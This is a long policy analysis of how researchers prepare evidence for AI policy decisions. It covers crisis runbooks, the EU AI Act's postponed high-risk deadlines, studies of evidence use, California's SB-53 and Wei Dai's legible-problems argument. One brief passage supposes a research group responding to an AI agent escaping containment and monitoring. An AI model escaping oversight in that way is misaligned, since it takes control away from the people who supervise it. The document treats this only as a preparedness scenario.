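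The memo recommends working backward from the runbook to find what is missing now. If the first task is to call an adviser on a congressional committee, someone has to have met that adviser already. The author expects many organisations to guess the wrong crisis but thinks an imperfect plan is better than none. Much of a runbook, such as the phone list and the rule about who may speak to journalists, would still apply to a different crisis.

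The author later added that some people had found planning inspired by the memo very helpful in responding to the OpenAI incident that summer. This evidence is thin because it is second-hand, comes from people who liked the idea enough to report back, and doesn't include what they did differently. The author also admitted that they hadn't finished a runbook of their own. Even so, the advice takes little effort to follow. The main danger, which the author identifies in the memo, is that an organisation that declares a crisis too early will damage its own credibility and that of its allies. Fear of doing so will probably make most organisations start too late.

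A research group's runbook should differ from a campaigner's. If an AI agent escapes, the group might spend the first day pulling the inventory records on containment and monitoring, marking any that have expired, and telling its contact at the AI Office which questions it can answer. It might spend the second day rerunning one test. The runbook should also list what the group will refuse to say, such as what caused the incident, until it has seen technical evidence.

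### What readiness costs

Readiness is expensive because people have to keep time free for questions that may never be asked. If six researchers each reserve one day a week, the organisation pays the equivalent of 1.2 full-time salaries for that time. When there are no questions, they can spend the day on work they can drop at an hour's notice, such as retesting old findings and updating the inventory. This removes most of the waste, but not all, because some researchers won't enjoy a job made up of interruptible tasks.

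Finding money for standing capacity is harder than finding useful work for it. Funders like to pay for reports, which they can count and show to a board, and a year without urgent questions looks like a year without results. One solution is for a ministry or foundation to pay a fixed annual retainer that covers upkeep and a certain number of answers. A think tank with one large client may hesitate to give it bad news, but a promise to publish every answer after a few months would help. The Scientific Panel's rules are stronger, requiring the secretariat to publish the panel's opinions without undue delay unless doing so would reveal confidential business information or harm the EU's strategic interests.

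Experts may also end up answering questions outside their field, because officials in a hurry call people they know, and those people like to be helpful. Even the Scientific Panel is thinly spread, because its 60 members cover at least eight areas, from cyberattacks to the measurement of computing power. If the areas were equal in size, each would have seven or eight specialists, so most of the 31 votes needed for any alert would have to come from people who work on something else. Those members are a useful check on specialists who exaggerate the importance of their own subject, but they could also block a warning they don't understand. A small team can reduce the problem by naming the author and the author's field on every answer, and by having someone to recommend when it doesn't know the answer.

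Some experts serve several bodies at once. Yoshua Bengio co-chairs the UN's panel, sits on the EU's and leads the *International AI Safety Report*, which now also issues short updates. In a serious crisis, all three would want his time in the same week. When the same people appear on several lists of named experts, fewer are available than the lists suggest, so each organisation should ask its experts where else they have promised to help.

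A think tank with ten staff probably shouldn't build all of this alone. Five such groups could share a roster, use the same review method and take turns being on call, with each covering the subject it knows best. They would save money and give officials a single number to call. The main obstacle is that they compete for the same funders, and each would like to answer first.

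## The AI Act's August 2026 date: what was ready and what moved

When the EU published the AI Act in July 2024, the deadline of 2 August 2026 looked safe to plan around because it was written into the law and two years away. The most demanding rules due that day covered listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring. Companies would have to manage risks, control data quality, keep records, arrange human oversight, and make their systems accurate and secure.

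On the same day, companies would have to start marking AI-generated content and telling people when they were dealing with an AI system. Each member state was to have a regulatory sandbox running, and the European Commission would gain the power to fine providers of general-purpose models. The high-risk rules for regulated products would follow a year later.

### What had to exist first

The Act sets out its high-risk requirements in broad terms, so most companies would look to harmonised standards for the details. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, were still writing these in a joint committee with members from more than 20 countries. A company can comply without following the standards, but then it isn't presumed to comply and may have to pay for an outside assessment.

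Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name the authorities that would supervise AI systems and to set penalties. Some high-risk systems need approval from a notified body, an independent assessor that a national authority has to designate first. If a member state named its authority late, it could therefore delay the designation of assessors and the approval of systems that need them.

The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which accompanied the proposal to postpone the rules, lists at least ten sets of guidelines that the Commission still planned to issue, including guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. At that point, the rules were due to apply in less than nine months.

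The Commission later proposed allowing six months between the arrival of such tools and the start of the rules for listed uses. On that schedule, the standards and guidelines would have had to arrive by 2 February 2026 for the rules to start on 2 August 2026.

### When the delay became foreseeable

The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, while legislators were still negotiating the Act, and did not update the request to match the final text until June 2025, 11 months after the Act was published. CEN and CENELEC had already missed their first deadline, in April 2025. Euronews (2025) reported that month that the two bodies expected the work to extend into 2026, because even finished drafts would need editing, an assessment by the Commission, consultations and votes.

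In April 2025, a careful forecaster could have concluded that companies would get the standards late, possibly after the rules applied. But late standards would not by themselves move the law's date. A Commission spokesperson told Euronews (2025) that the Commission might consider temporary alternatives to help companies comply, which suggested that it hoped to keep the date. However, the Commission's 2025 work programme already included a package of amendments to digital laws, planned for the last quarter of the year, which could be used to change the date.

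By the end of September the signs were much stronger. CEN and CENELEC had missed their second deadline, 31 August, and many member states had not named their authorities. On 23 September, national delegations received a set of slides, the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025). Their timeline put the high-risk rules in August 2026 and the first standards in the third or fourth quarter of that year. Even the earliest of those dates was five months later than companies needed.

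The Council had restricted the slides' distribution, so a researcher would have needed a contact in a national delegation or standards body to learn about them. The slides gave the revised deadline for the standards as August 2026, but the Commission uses August 2025. A delegate who relied on the slides might not have realised that CEN and CENELEC had already missed the earlier deadline.

A month later, everyone else could draw the same conclusion. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), published on 23 October, announced emergency measures to finish the standards faster. Even with these measures, the two bodies were aiming for the fourth quarter of 2026.

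The table gives rough odds for each stage. They are judgements, and hindsight has probably pushed them up.

| Date | What a forecaster could know | Chance that the high-risk date would move |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | The Act is final and the standards are due in nine months | 15% |
| End of April 2025 | The standards are late, and the Commission plans to amend digital laws | 35% |
| End of September 2025 | The second deadline has passed, many authorities are missing, and the Commission is collecting evidence for its amendments | 70% |
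| 19 November 2025 | The Commission has proposed a postponement | 85% |
| End of March 2026 | The Council and Parliament support the same new dates | 95% |

In the earlier worked example, a study of one rule was the better choice only while the chance of delay stayed below about 37%. On these odds, a team facing that choice should have changed its mind between April and September 2025, when it still had at least ten months to do something else.

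### How legislators moved the date

On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, which would tie the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of the tools that companies were waiting for. According to the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus* (2025), a presentation to member states, the rules would apply to listed uses six months after the Commission decided that enough tools were available, and to products after 12 months. If it never made that decision, the rules would apply to listed uses on 2 December 2027 and to products on 2 August 2028.

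Business groups disagreed about this mechanism. Niestadt (2026) reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament, that SME United, which represents small businesses, wanted the dates to depend on the standards. CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, wanted fixed dates. The Council, which represents the member states, chose fixed dates on 13 March 2026, and two parliamentary committees did the same five days later, by 101 votes to 9. Fixed dates are easier to plan around, but the legislators chose the latest dates in the Commission's proposal, which removed any chance that the rules would start sooner.

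Parliament adopted its negotiating position on 26 March and began talks with the Council that day. According to the Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU’s Digital and AI Omnibus* (2026), the negotiators planned their last session for 28 April. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that they missed that date because they disagreed about products already covered by EU safety law. They reached a provisional deal on 7 May.

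Parliament approved the deal on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the Council followed on 29 June. The two institutions signed the regulation on 8 July and published it on 24 July. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original rules were due to apply. If the talks had lasted a few more weeks, companies would have been bound by rules that almost everyone in the negotiations wanted to postpone.

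These dates come from the European Union's official text and settle the disagreement between sources mentioned earlier. The 29 May date in the European Parliament's timeline matches no step in the procedure and is probably a mistake for 29 June. The Slovenian regulator's date, 8 July, is the day of signature, when it was too late to change anything.

The decision date for the length of the postponement came much earlier than any of these. By 18 March, the Council and the committees had picked identical dates, so the negotiators had little reason to reopen them. Other questions stayed open longer, including how much extra time providers of existing generative AI systems should get before they had to mark AI-generated content. The Commission and the Council wanted six months, the committees wanted three, and the final text gives four. A good study of how long it takes to add such marks to an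 existing system could have been useful until early May.

### What moved and what held

The following account draws on the official text and a summary that the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) published on the day the changes took effect.

| Rule | Date in the 2024 Act | Date after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk rules for listed uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules for regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
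| At least one regulatory sandbox in each member state | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Marking AI-generated content: systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Marking AI-generated content: new systems | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
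| Ban on AI systems that make intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

Headlines about a delayed AI Act were therefore only partly right. Teams that had prepared evidence about general-purpose models could use it on the original schedule, but those that had studied recruitment software had to wait another 16 months for the relevant rules. Machinery no longer falls directly under the high-risk rules, and the Commission will instead add AI requirements to the separate law on machines.

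The postponement also exempts more systems. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply is exempt from most of them unless its design later changes significantly, although public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030. A company that launches a recruitment tool in November 2027 can therefore keep selling it unchanged without meeting requirements that would have applied under the original schedule. Legislators also clarified that selling a single unit before the rules apply exempts later units of the same model.

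The new ban is a good example of Howlett's spillover windows. The Commission had not proposed it, but by March 2026 both the Council and the parliamentary committees had added a version to a bill that was mainly about deadlines and paperwork. Legislators justified the ban by pointing to the spread of "nudification" apps since the original Act passed. A 2024 calendar of the Act would not have shown this opportunity, but researchers who already had data on such apps had about four months to present it, between the November proposal and the March positions.

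### The evidence for postponing

The European Commission opened a call for evidence on 16 September 2025, asking for "research and best practices" (*Commission collects feedback to simplify rules on data, cybersecurity and artificial intelligence*, 2025). The call closed on 14 October, and the proposal appeared 36 days later. Four weeks is long enough to submit a finished study but not to carry one out, so the call favoured people who had their evidence ready.

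The Commission also used an earlier consultation on its AI strategy, a round table, a panel of small businesses, and a survey of companies that had pledged under the AI Pact to meet some of the Act's requirements early. In the strategy consultation, 77.5% of companies developing AI named the lack of standards, guidance or other tools as their main difficulty. The AI Pact survey ran for two weeks in September and received 44 responses. Of those respondents, 75% had problems with unclear requirements and a lack of guidance, and 52.5% had problems with delayed standards.

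These answers support the claim that companies were struggling, but they don't clearly support postponement as the remedy. More companies in the survey complained about unclear rules and missing guidance, which the Commission could have addressed itself, than about standards. On the small-business panel, 30% were unsure what the Act covered or which rules applied, while 18% mentioned access to standards, guidance or other tools. Niestadt reports that small businesses responding to the call for evidence asked for more support and simpler compliance rather than legal changes.

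The Commission's estimate of the savings has a weaker basis. It started from its 2021 figures for the Act, which put companies' maximum compliance costs at €100–500 million a year and verification costs at about €100 million. It then used the AI Pact survey to estimate that costs would be 34% higher without standards:

0.34 × (€100–500 million + €100 million) = €68–204 million a year

According to the European Commission, 20% of respondents expected costs to rise by more than 80%, 13.33% expected a rise of 50–80%, and 26.67% expected 20–50%. The rest gave no figure. With no more than 44 responses in total, those percentages are possible only if 15 or 30 companies answered the question, so three or six companies expected the largest increase.

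The average is 34% if the top group is counted as 80%, the other two groups as the midpoints of their ranges, and everyone who gave no figure as zero. Excluding those who gave no figure, the average would be about 57% and the savings about €113–340 million. The Commission may have underestimated the savings, but both figures depend on a handful of volunteers. Almost half of the companies surveyed had more than 750 employees, so the survey is a poor guide to what small firms would pay.

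Officials made no comparable estimate of how much the delay would harm the people the rules were meant to protect. They acknowledged that the delay could postpone benefits for fundamental rights, such as less discrimination by AI systems, but considered this proportionate because applying the rules on time might be "practically not feasible or extremely costly". They may be right, but a reader can't compare a saving in euros with a harm that nobody has tried to measure. A study of how often recruitment or credit-scoring systems treat people unfairly would have helped fill this gap if it had been ready by October 2025.

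The Commission made no separate impact assessment, the detailed study of options and effects that normally accompanies an important proposal. It argued that the amendments were technical, but that is hard to say of a change that might save companies €204 million a year. Niestadt points out that the Commission's own guidance requires an assessment when a proposal is likely to have a major impact or when there is a choice between policy options. Here the options included a shorter delay and temporary specifications in place of the missing standards.

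The Commission had known since April 2025 that the standards would be late. If it had started comparing the options then, it would have had seven months before its proposal. Instead it was unprepared, like an outside group that waits for a consultation to open, and by the autumn there was probably too little time for a full assessment.

### Supporters and critics

Legislators wrote in the regulation's preamble that they extended the deadlines because standards, guidance and national authorities were all late, and starting the rules without them would raise costs by more than keeping the date could justify. The European Economic and Social Committee, which represents employers, workers and civil society, agreed that the deadlines should match the standards. Two telecommunications associations wanted a longer delay, until a full year after the standards were in place. Daniel Schnurr of the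 think tank CERRE found the extension reasonable.

The lack of authorities is the more persuasive part of this case. A company can follow the Act without a standard, at greater expense, but a country can't enforce it without a supervisor. If the rules had started on time, careful companies would have paid to comply while others ignored the rules with little risk.

Critics objected to both the delay and the way the Commission prepared it. The European consumer organisation BEUC said the changes went far beyond targeted amendments. EDRi (2025), a network of digital rights groups, complained about very short consultations, "reality checks" aimed at industry, and missing impact assessments. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, rejected the claim that the changes were technical. The Jacques Delors Centre also criticised the lack of a proper assessment, although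 it wrote about the whole digital package, not only the high-risk dates.

The complaints about procedure are the easiest to verify, and the record largely supports them, but they don't show that postponement was the wrong choice. A proper assessment might also have led to a delay, perhaps a shorter one or one with interim rules for the systems most likely to harm people.

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) criticises the amendment from the opposite direction, arguing that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has only given itself more time. This is a useful warning to anyone preparing evidence that the rules themselves are still disputed. People who think the Act is too strict or too weak can all use the extra months to collect data.

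### What became of work aimed at the date

The quality management standard, EN 18286, came closest to being ready. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC said they would open the draft for public comment within weeks. They approved the standard in June 2026, according to *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. BSI, the British standards body, announced the standard's publication in *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) on 24 July, the day the postponement appeared in the Official Journal.

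Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that companies gained a presumption of compliance only on 14 October, when the Commission listed the standard there. This is the October date given earlier for the first standard. Under the original schedule, companies would have spent ten weeks under the high-risk rules without the presumption. They now have more than 13 months to put the standard into practice before those rules apply.

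The other standards were still unfinished in October 2026. The emergency measures for meeting the date put a small group of experts in charge of finishing six of the most delayed drafts. They also let CEN and CENELEC skip the final vote on a standard if the public consultation went well, and save any comments for the next edition. If a researcher found a flaw in a proposed test during the consultation, the standard might therefore be published before the flaw was fixed. The law firm CMS reports that several members of the drafting committee warned that the measures could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences.

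In September 2025, the standards bodies stopped registering proposals for AI standards that the Commission had not requested, according to the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from ETUC, Europe's trade union confederation. They acknowledged that the market needed some of these standards, but the pause was to last until the public consultation on the requested ones ended. Two months after the pause began, the Commission proposed moving the August 2026 deadline.

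The Commission's Joint Research Centre published a brief for the drafters on what the standards should contain. The brief came out after the Act entered into force but while the committee was still writing, early enough to affect the drafts. The delay gave the committee more time to use the advice, but this doesn't show that it did.

Preparations for supervising general-purpose models, including the appointment of the Scientific Panel, fared better because that part of the schedule held.

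The AI Pact companies had started to comply before they had to, so the Commission asked them for cost figures, which hardly anyone else had. Their answers became part of the case for postponing the rules they had prepared for. Consumer groups and some standards bodies had warned the Commission that slowing down could discourage companies from investing in compliance. Lewis Silkin advises companies to keep preparing, since most of the underlying duties are the same and take a long time to meet. But companies that did nothing until the summer of 2026 saved money, and some of those that prepared early may be slower to do so next time.

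## Whether prepared evidence gets used

A study can be ready by the decision date and still go unread. Researchers have studied what makes officials use research for about 40 years, and they often conclude that timing matters. They have found much less evidence that preparing a study early changes what a government does.

### What reviews of evidence use have found

*A systematic review of barriers to and facilitators* (Oliver, Innvar and colleagues, 2014) covers 145 studies of what helps or hinders officials in using research, selected from 6,879 screened records. The studies covered more than 59 countries and mostly concerned health. The reviewers counted how many studies reported each factor as a barrier and how many reported it as a help.

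| Factor | Studies naming it as a barrier | Studies naming it as a help |
|---|---|---|
| Access to research | 63 | 65 |
| Clarity, relevance and reliability of findings | 54 | 46 |
| Timing or opportunity | 42 | 24 |
| Political will | 13 | 21 |
| Collaboration | 8 | 49 |
| Researchers' relationships with policymakers | 8 | 39 |

Timing was the third most common barrier to using evidence, appearing in 29% of the studies. The category seems to include both research that arrives too late and officials who have no time to read it. Preparing evidence earlier would fix only the first problem.

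The counts also measure how often people mention a factor, which may differ from how much it matters. Most of the studies relied on interviews or surveys, and only 14 reported documentary proof of how policymakers used evidence. Academics wrote or co-wrote 137 of the studies, and a researcher whose paper had no effect may prefer to blame the timing rather than the paper itself. Oliver and colleagues did not grade the studies' quality, and they warn that self-reports on such a contentious subject may be unreliable.

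Two smaller reviews, of 24 and 18 studies, reached similar conclusions. Oliver, Lorenc and Innvær (2014), in *New directions in evidence-based policy research*, compared all three and asked whether the same barriers keep appearing because they are real or because researchers keep using the same methods. The review of 24 studies also found that research is more likely to be used if it confirms current policy. Some evidence that seemed well timed may therefore have been used because officials already agreed with it.

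The policy scholar Carol Weiss distinguished several ways that research gets used. In direct use, a finding changes a particular decision. Research can also slowly change how officials understand a problem, which Weiss called enlightenment. In strategic use, officials cite research to support a position they already hold. A government paper can cite the research in all three cases, so a citation alone doesn't show that the evidence changed a decision.

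Later research has not settled the question. *Research evidence use in local government-led public health interventions*, a systematic review, found that few studies describe how officials use research. The best remaining evidence comes from individual cases.

### Lead in petrol and the Lawton Review

According to Rose and colleagues, the British government used the royal commission's report on lead in petrol in the House of Commons within an hour of its publication, and acted on its recommendations within a few months. An hour is too short for ministers to read a report and change their minds, so they had probably seen it in advance or were already close to a decision. If so, their use of it was partly strategic. The commission argued from cost instead of health, which may still have made it easier for ministers to act, but nobody can say whether they would have acted anyway.

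The Lawton Review on English conservation proposed conservation across whole landscapes, and the government's White Paper adopted that position. This looks more like direct use, because a specific idea can be traced from the evidence to the policy. The evidence about why the government adopted it comes largely from the 38 interviews, which asked people to explain a success after the event. Most of the studies in the reviews have the same weakness.

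The review also benefited from an election result outside its writers' control. They could have published equally good work under a government with no interest in the environment. Preparation was necessary in the limited sense that the White Paper could not have cited a report that had not been written.

### The Cyberspace Solarium Commission

The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, created by the US Congress, published 82 recommendations on cybersecurity in March 2020. That December, the public learned that hackers had broken into government networks through SolarWinds software. In 2022, Congress passed a law requiring critical infrastructure operators to report cyber incidents. The blogger gabsherm writes in *The Pre-Positioning Problem* that the law drew heavily on the commission's recommendations, roughly 80% of which were implemented over five years.

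The 80% figure is too high if "implemented" means finished. The *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (2025) from FDD, the think tank that houses the commission's successor, counts about 35% of the recommendations as fully implemented, 34% as nearing implementation and 17% as on track. The year before, FDD counted 48% as implemented and another 32% in a less advanced category. The 80% claim probably comes from adding those two figures.

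The share of finished recommendations has also fallen. It rose from 22% in the August 2021 count that MeriTalk reported to 48% in 2024, then dropped to 35%, a loss of about ten recommendations in a year. FDD says the country's progress on cybersecurity is stalling and in some areas slipping. Governments can undo what they have done, so a team that records a recommendation as adopted should check again later.

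The implementation rate doesn't show whether early publication produced the 2022 law. The commission published its report nine months before the breach became public, but Congress took more than a year after the disclosure to pass the law. A competent team could have drafted a reporting requirement in that time, so publishing early may have helped mainly by making the idea familiar. The commission's co-chairs were also sitting members of Congress, an advantage few research groups have.

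gabsherm gives two other American examples. The bank rescue of 2008 grew out of a three-page proposal that the Treasury had drafted months earlier, and the PATRIOT Act, passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, used surveillance proposals that had been waiting for political support. The blogger acknowledges that all three laws came from relationships inside government. They are also examples of prepared proposals more than of prepared evidence, and a proposal can be ready without being good.

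### California's report and the law that followed

The best-documented AI case is from California. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB-1047, a bill on the most powerful AI models, partly because he thought it lacked an empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. That month he asked three academics and policy experts to prepare a report. Their working group published a draft in March 2025 and the final version on 17 June. Newsom signed a new law, SB-53, 104 days later.

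*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) set out principles and explained how legislators might apply them, but took no position on any particular bill. The table compares its main recommendations with SB 53, using an unofficial copy of the law (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) and a legislative analysis of the bill (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, 2025).

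| Recommendation | What SB-53 does |
|---|---|
| Companies should publish information about safety, security, testing, training data and how people use their models | Requires large developers to publish information on the first three; leaves out the last two, though an earlier state law covers training data |
| Outsiders should evaluate models, with legal protection for good-faith researchers | Large developers must explain how they use outside evaluators; no duty to use any, and no protection for researchers |
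| Whistleblower protection could cover dangers that break no law; legislators should consider whether to include contractors | Covers catastrophic dangers, but only for employees who work on the relevant risks; excludes contractors |
| Developers should have to report incidents and users should be able to; the definition should start narrow | Developers have 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger; the public may also report; three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm |
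| Officials should be able to update or replace the thresholds that decide which companies the rules cover | Sets thresholds of computing power and revenue; a state department recommends changes each year, but the legislature has to make them |

The bill matches the report most closely on incident reporting. The committee's analysis quotes the report's recommendation for a mixed system and explains that recent amendments added it to the bill. This is unusually direct evidence that a report shaped a law.

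The legislature adopted much less on outside evaluation. Bommasani and colleagues named whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information as key instruments for transparency. The law's opening findings repeat that sentence almost word for word but omit third-party evaluations. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement to address opponents' concerns.

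The report probably didn't create the demand for a law, since the vetoed SB-1047 had already included whistleblower protections, audits and reporting requirements. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes the early 2025 version of SB-53 as largely a whistleblower bill, without the reporting or auditing duties. The legislature restored the reporting requirements after the working group recommended them. The report's main contribution may have been to show which parts of SB-1047 the governor could accept, since he had commissioned the report and would decide whether to sign the new bill.

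In a statement published by the Office of Governor Newsom (2025), the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, thanked Newsom for convening the working group. Wiener had good reason to praise Newsom, who had just signed his bill, so the committee's comparison of the text is better evidence of the group's influence.

This is only partly a case of preparing early. The writers started after the veto, but they finished in nine months because they could use existing work. They relied on the first *International AI Safety Report* for the risks and on the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index for companies' secrecy. Some of them had also helped write an earlier recommendation on incident reporting for a national advisory committee. gabsherm describes that committee as dormant, and Congress has not passed an AI incident-reporting law, but California's government used the idea. A team whose evidence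 one government ignores should consider who else faces the same question.

### Why the failures are hard to find

Lists of success stories have survivorship bias because they include only the cases that someone noticed. A report that changes a law gets citations, interviews and perhaps an academic study, while a report that nobody reads usually leaves only a file on a website. Its writers have little reason to publicize the failure, and officials can't explain why they ignored something they never saw.

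Studying only successful proposals can make preparation look useful even if it has no effect. Suppose researchers prepare 160 proposals well in advance and write 40 in a hurry, and governments adopt 10% of each group. Of the 20 adopted proposals, 16 (80%) will have been prepared in advance. Someone who studies only those 20 may conclude that preparation works, although governments adopted hurried proposals at the same rate.

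Oliver and colleagues compare the three reviews and make a similar complaint about the whole field. They argue that studying how to increase the use of research draws attention to exceptional cases and away from the ordinary work of government.

A few failures did leave records. Rose and colleagues describe two American conservation proposals from the 1990s. A law to protect the California desert passed with help from the new Clinton administration and a strong supporter in the Senate. A proposal to protect more wilderness in the Northern Rockies failed repeatedly because the region's members of Congress opposed it. The two campaigns may have differed in other ways, but the comparison suggests that local opposition can outweigh support from the national government.

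Other failures are partial. About 14% of the Solarium recommendations were neither implemented nor on track after five years, despite the commission's connections. California's legislature adopted the working group's advice on incidents but not its call to protect outside researchers. In Europe, teams prepared evidence for the high-risk rules due in August 2026, but the date moved. Each of these cases involved a well-known law or institution and is therefore more visible than average, so together they probably understate how often officials ignore prepared work.

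Evaluators can also underestimate how much research gets used. If research gradually changes how officials think, they may act on it years later without remembering its source. Rose and colleagues cite a study of protected areas in East Germany and Guatemala, where a change of regime made earlier research more relevant. Someone checking for results before the change would have counted that research as a failure.

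A fairer test would start with a list of prepared studies, made before anyone knew what officials would decide. Researchers could then track every study on the list and compare the outcomes with those on similar questions for which nobody had prepared. An evidence inventory already contains much of the information they would need. If several organizations shared their records, including those of studies that officials didn't use, researchers could estimate within a few years how often officials use prepared evidence.

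### Political will as the bottleneck

The strongest objection is that governments lack the will to act, and that more research won't create it. Many safety measures are already well understood. For years, experts have recommended that companies selling synthetic DNA check orders for dangerous sequences, but in September 2026 California's legislature was only just sending the governor a bill to require it. A minister who believes that catastrophic AI risks are science fiction will probably ignore another careful study.

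On this view, money for AI policy should go first to people who meet officials repeatedly and explain the danger. Officials who adopt a rule without understanding the reason for it may drop it as soon as it becomes inconvenient. Governments can even use research to avoid acting, since they can always ask for another report.

The Northern Rockies case supports this objection, since more data on wilderness would hardly have persuaded members of Congress who opposed the proposal. The table from the 2014 review seems to be evidence against it, because fewer studies reported political will as a barrier than reported timing. But most of those studies examined how research is used, often by interviewing researchers, so they are a poor test of what drives policy as a whole.

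The first reply is that political will can rise much faster than researchers can produce evidence. Suppose the chance of a good law is the chance that politicians want one, multiplied by the chance that good evidence and proposals are ready. If those chances are 5% and 40%, the result is 2%. Raising readiness to 60% would add only one percentage point, while raising political will to 15% would add four. While political will is that low, a funder should favor advocacy.

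If an accident then pushes the chance that politicians want a law to 60%, the same improvement in readiness adds 12 points. By then, it may be too late to start the work. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why low political will is a weak argument for stopping preparation, and why preparation can look like a waste of money for years.

Many regulatory decisions also don't depend on a sudden rise in political will. If a law requires officials to issue guidelines or define an incident, evidence can improve what they choose even if nobody in the government is especially worried about AI. Much of the work under the AI Act is of this kind, which is a good reason for a small research group to concentrate on decisions that officials can't avoid.

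Evidence can also help create political will. Whether Newsom's demand for an empirical basis was sincere or a convenient reason for a veto, the report he commissioned made it harder for him to reject the next bill on the same grounds. But this worked because a senator was ready to introduce another bill and campaign groups were ready to sponsor it.

The objection is therefore mostly right about countries where almost nobody in power takes the risks seriously. In those countries, researchers should spend more time talking to officials and less time refining answers to questions nobody has asked. The objection is much weaker where a decision is already scheduled.

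### Companies prepare for the same windows

Officials also hear from companies, which have their own proposals ready. On 9 September 2026, OpenAI's global affairs chief wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), "The AI policy window is open, for now. We intend to use it." OpenAI already had a blueprint for a federal law with common tests, independent assessments and incident reports. Lehane urged Congress to act before it adjourned, but by early December it had not passed such a law.

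The blueprint would apply its safety requirements only to the few companies building the most capable models. OpenAI would be one of them, so the proposal is not just an attempt to escape regulation. But the company would also play a large part in defining the tests it had to pass. Lehane wrote that OpenAI was developing its own incident-reporting framework and hoped it would inform federal policy. A legislator who needs a definition quickly may well start with one a company already uses.

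OpenAI also endorsed four California bills that day, including the one on DNA screening. Lehane said the company had not previously supported some of them but had reconsidered because of a recent jump in AI capabilities. All four had already passed the legislature, so the endorsement could influence whether the governor signed them but came too late to change their text.

The effect of companies' preparation is harder to measure. gabsherm puts the number of registered federal AI lobbyists at more than 3,500, but that figure probably includes many people who work on AI as one subject among several, and it doesn't show what the lobbyists changed.

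The California committee's analysis is more informative. Trade groups including the Chamber of Progress and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB-53 or asked for amendments, while Anthropic supported it. To address opponents' concerns, legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed the audits and the protection for contractors.

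The bill's last amendments before the committee's hearing are dated Friday, 5 September 2025, and the hearing was the following Thursday. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that some groups might not have had time to update their positions. An organization with a policy team in Sacramento could respond in six days, but a university researcher who had contributed to the original bill might not have heard that it had changed. Researchers who want a provision to survive should prepare evidence for the amendments as well as the bill, including an estimate of what the public would lose if legislators removed it.

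## Whether policy calendars narrow the research agenda

Officials are more likely to use a study that answers a question they have already asked, so a research team that wants its work used has a reason to stop asking other questions. If most of the field plans around regulatory dates, some dangers may get little attention because no official is due to decide anything about them.

This worry combines three claims:

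- Calendars favour short studies, because a team can finish a survey before a vote more easily than a long trial.
- Calendars favour questions that officials already recognise, because nobody schedules a decision about a problem they have never heard of.
- Calendars let the regulator's categories define the problem. Researchers who work on the AI Act may come to study "high-risk systems" as the law lists them, even if the worst dangers lie elsewhere.

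The bias towards short studies is the easiest to reduce, since it comes mostly from starting late. The AI Act gave two years' notice of its August 2026 date, which was enough time for a trial like the one on novices in the laboratory. Starting early doesn't help with the other two biases, and an evidence inventory can make them worse if every record begins with an official's question, because it then leaves out findings about anything officials haven't asked about.

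### Legible and illegible problems

In November 2025, Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has long written about AI risk, argued that work on problems officials understand can do more harm than good. Dai calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can readily see and understand it. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot. The argument is about existential risk, such as the extinction of humanity, and has five steps:

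1. Leaders are unlikely to deploy an advanced AI system, or let others deploy it, while a problem they can see appears unsolved.
2. They may well deploy it while problems they can't see remain unsolved.
3. Solving a legible problem therefore removes a reason to wait and brings deployment forward.
4. Earlier deployment leaves less time to solve the illegible problems.
5. Work on highly legible problems therefore has low or even negative value, much like work that makes AI more capable.

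When readers asked for examples of illegible problems, Dai listed many philosophical ones, such as how to make AI systems good at philosophical reasoning.

Critics mostly disputed the first step. One critic pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, had called itself "MechaHitler". Another predicted that competition would push companies to deploy a system even if they knew it had a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. The developers who worried in 2025 that their models might help with biological weapons are an intermediate case, because they added safeguards and then released the models.

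How often leaders wait is therefore crucial. Let p be the chance that they hold back a system until a given legible problem is solved. If they wait, solving it sooner costs time that others needed for the illegible problems, a loss of L. If they deploy anyway, having a solution makes the system safer, a benefit of B. Work on the legible problem is worthwhile when

(1 − p)·B > p·L, or p < B/(B + L)

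If the loss is three times as large as the benefit, the work is worthwhile only when p is below 25%. Nobody can measure B or L, but the formula helps show how regulation affects the argument. A law that forbids a company to release a model until it passes certain tests raises p for exactly the problems those tests cover. Dai's first step could therefore be true only for companies that need a regulator's approval. This makes Dai's argument a greater concern for researchers who prepare evidence for such a law than for most others.

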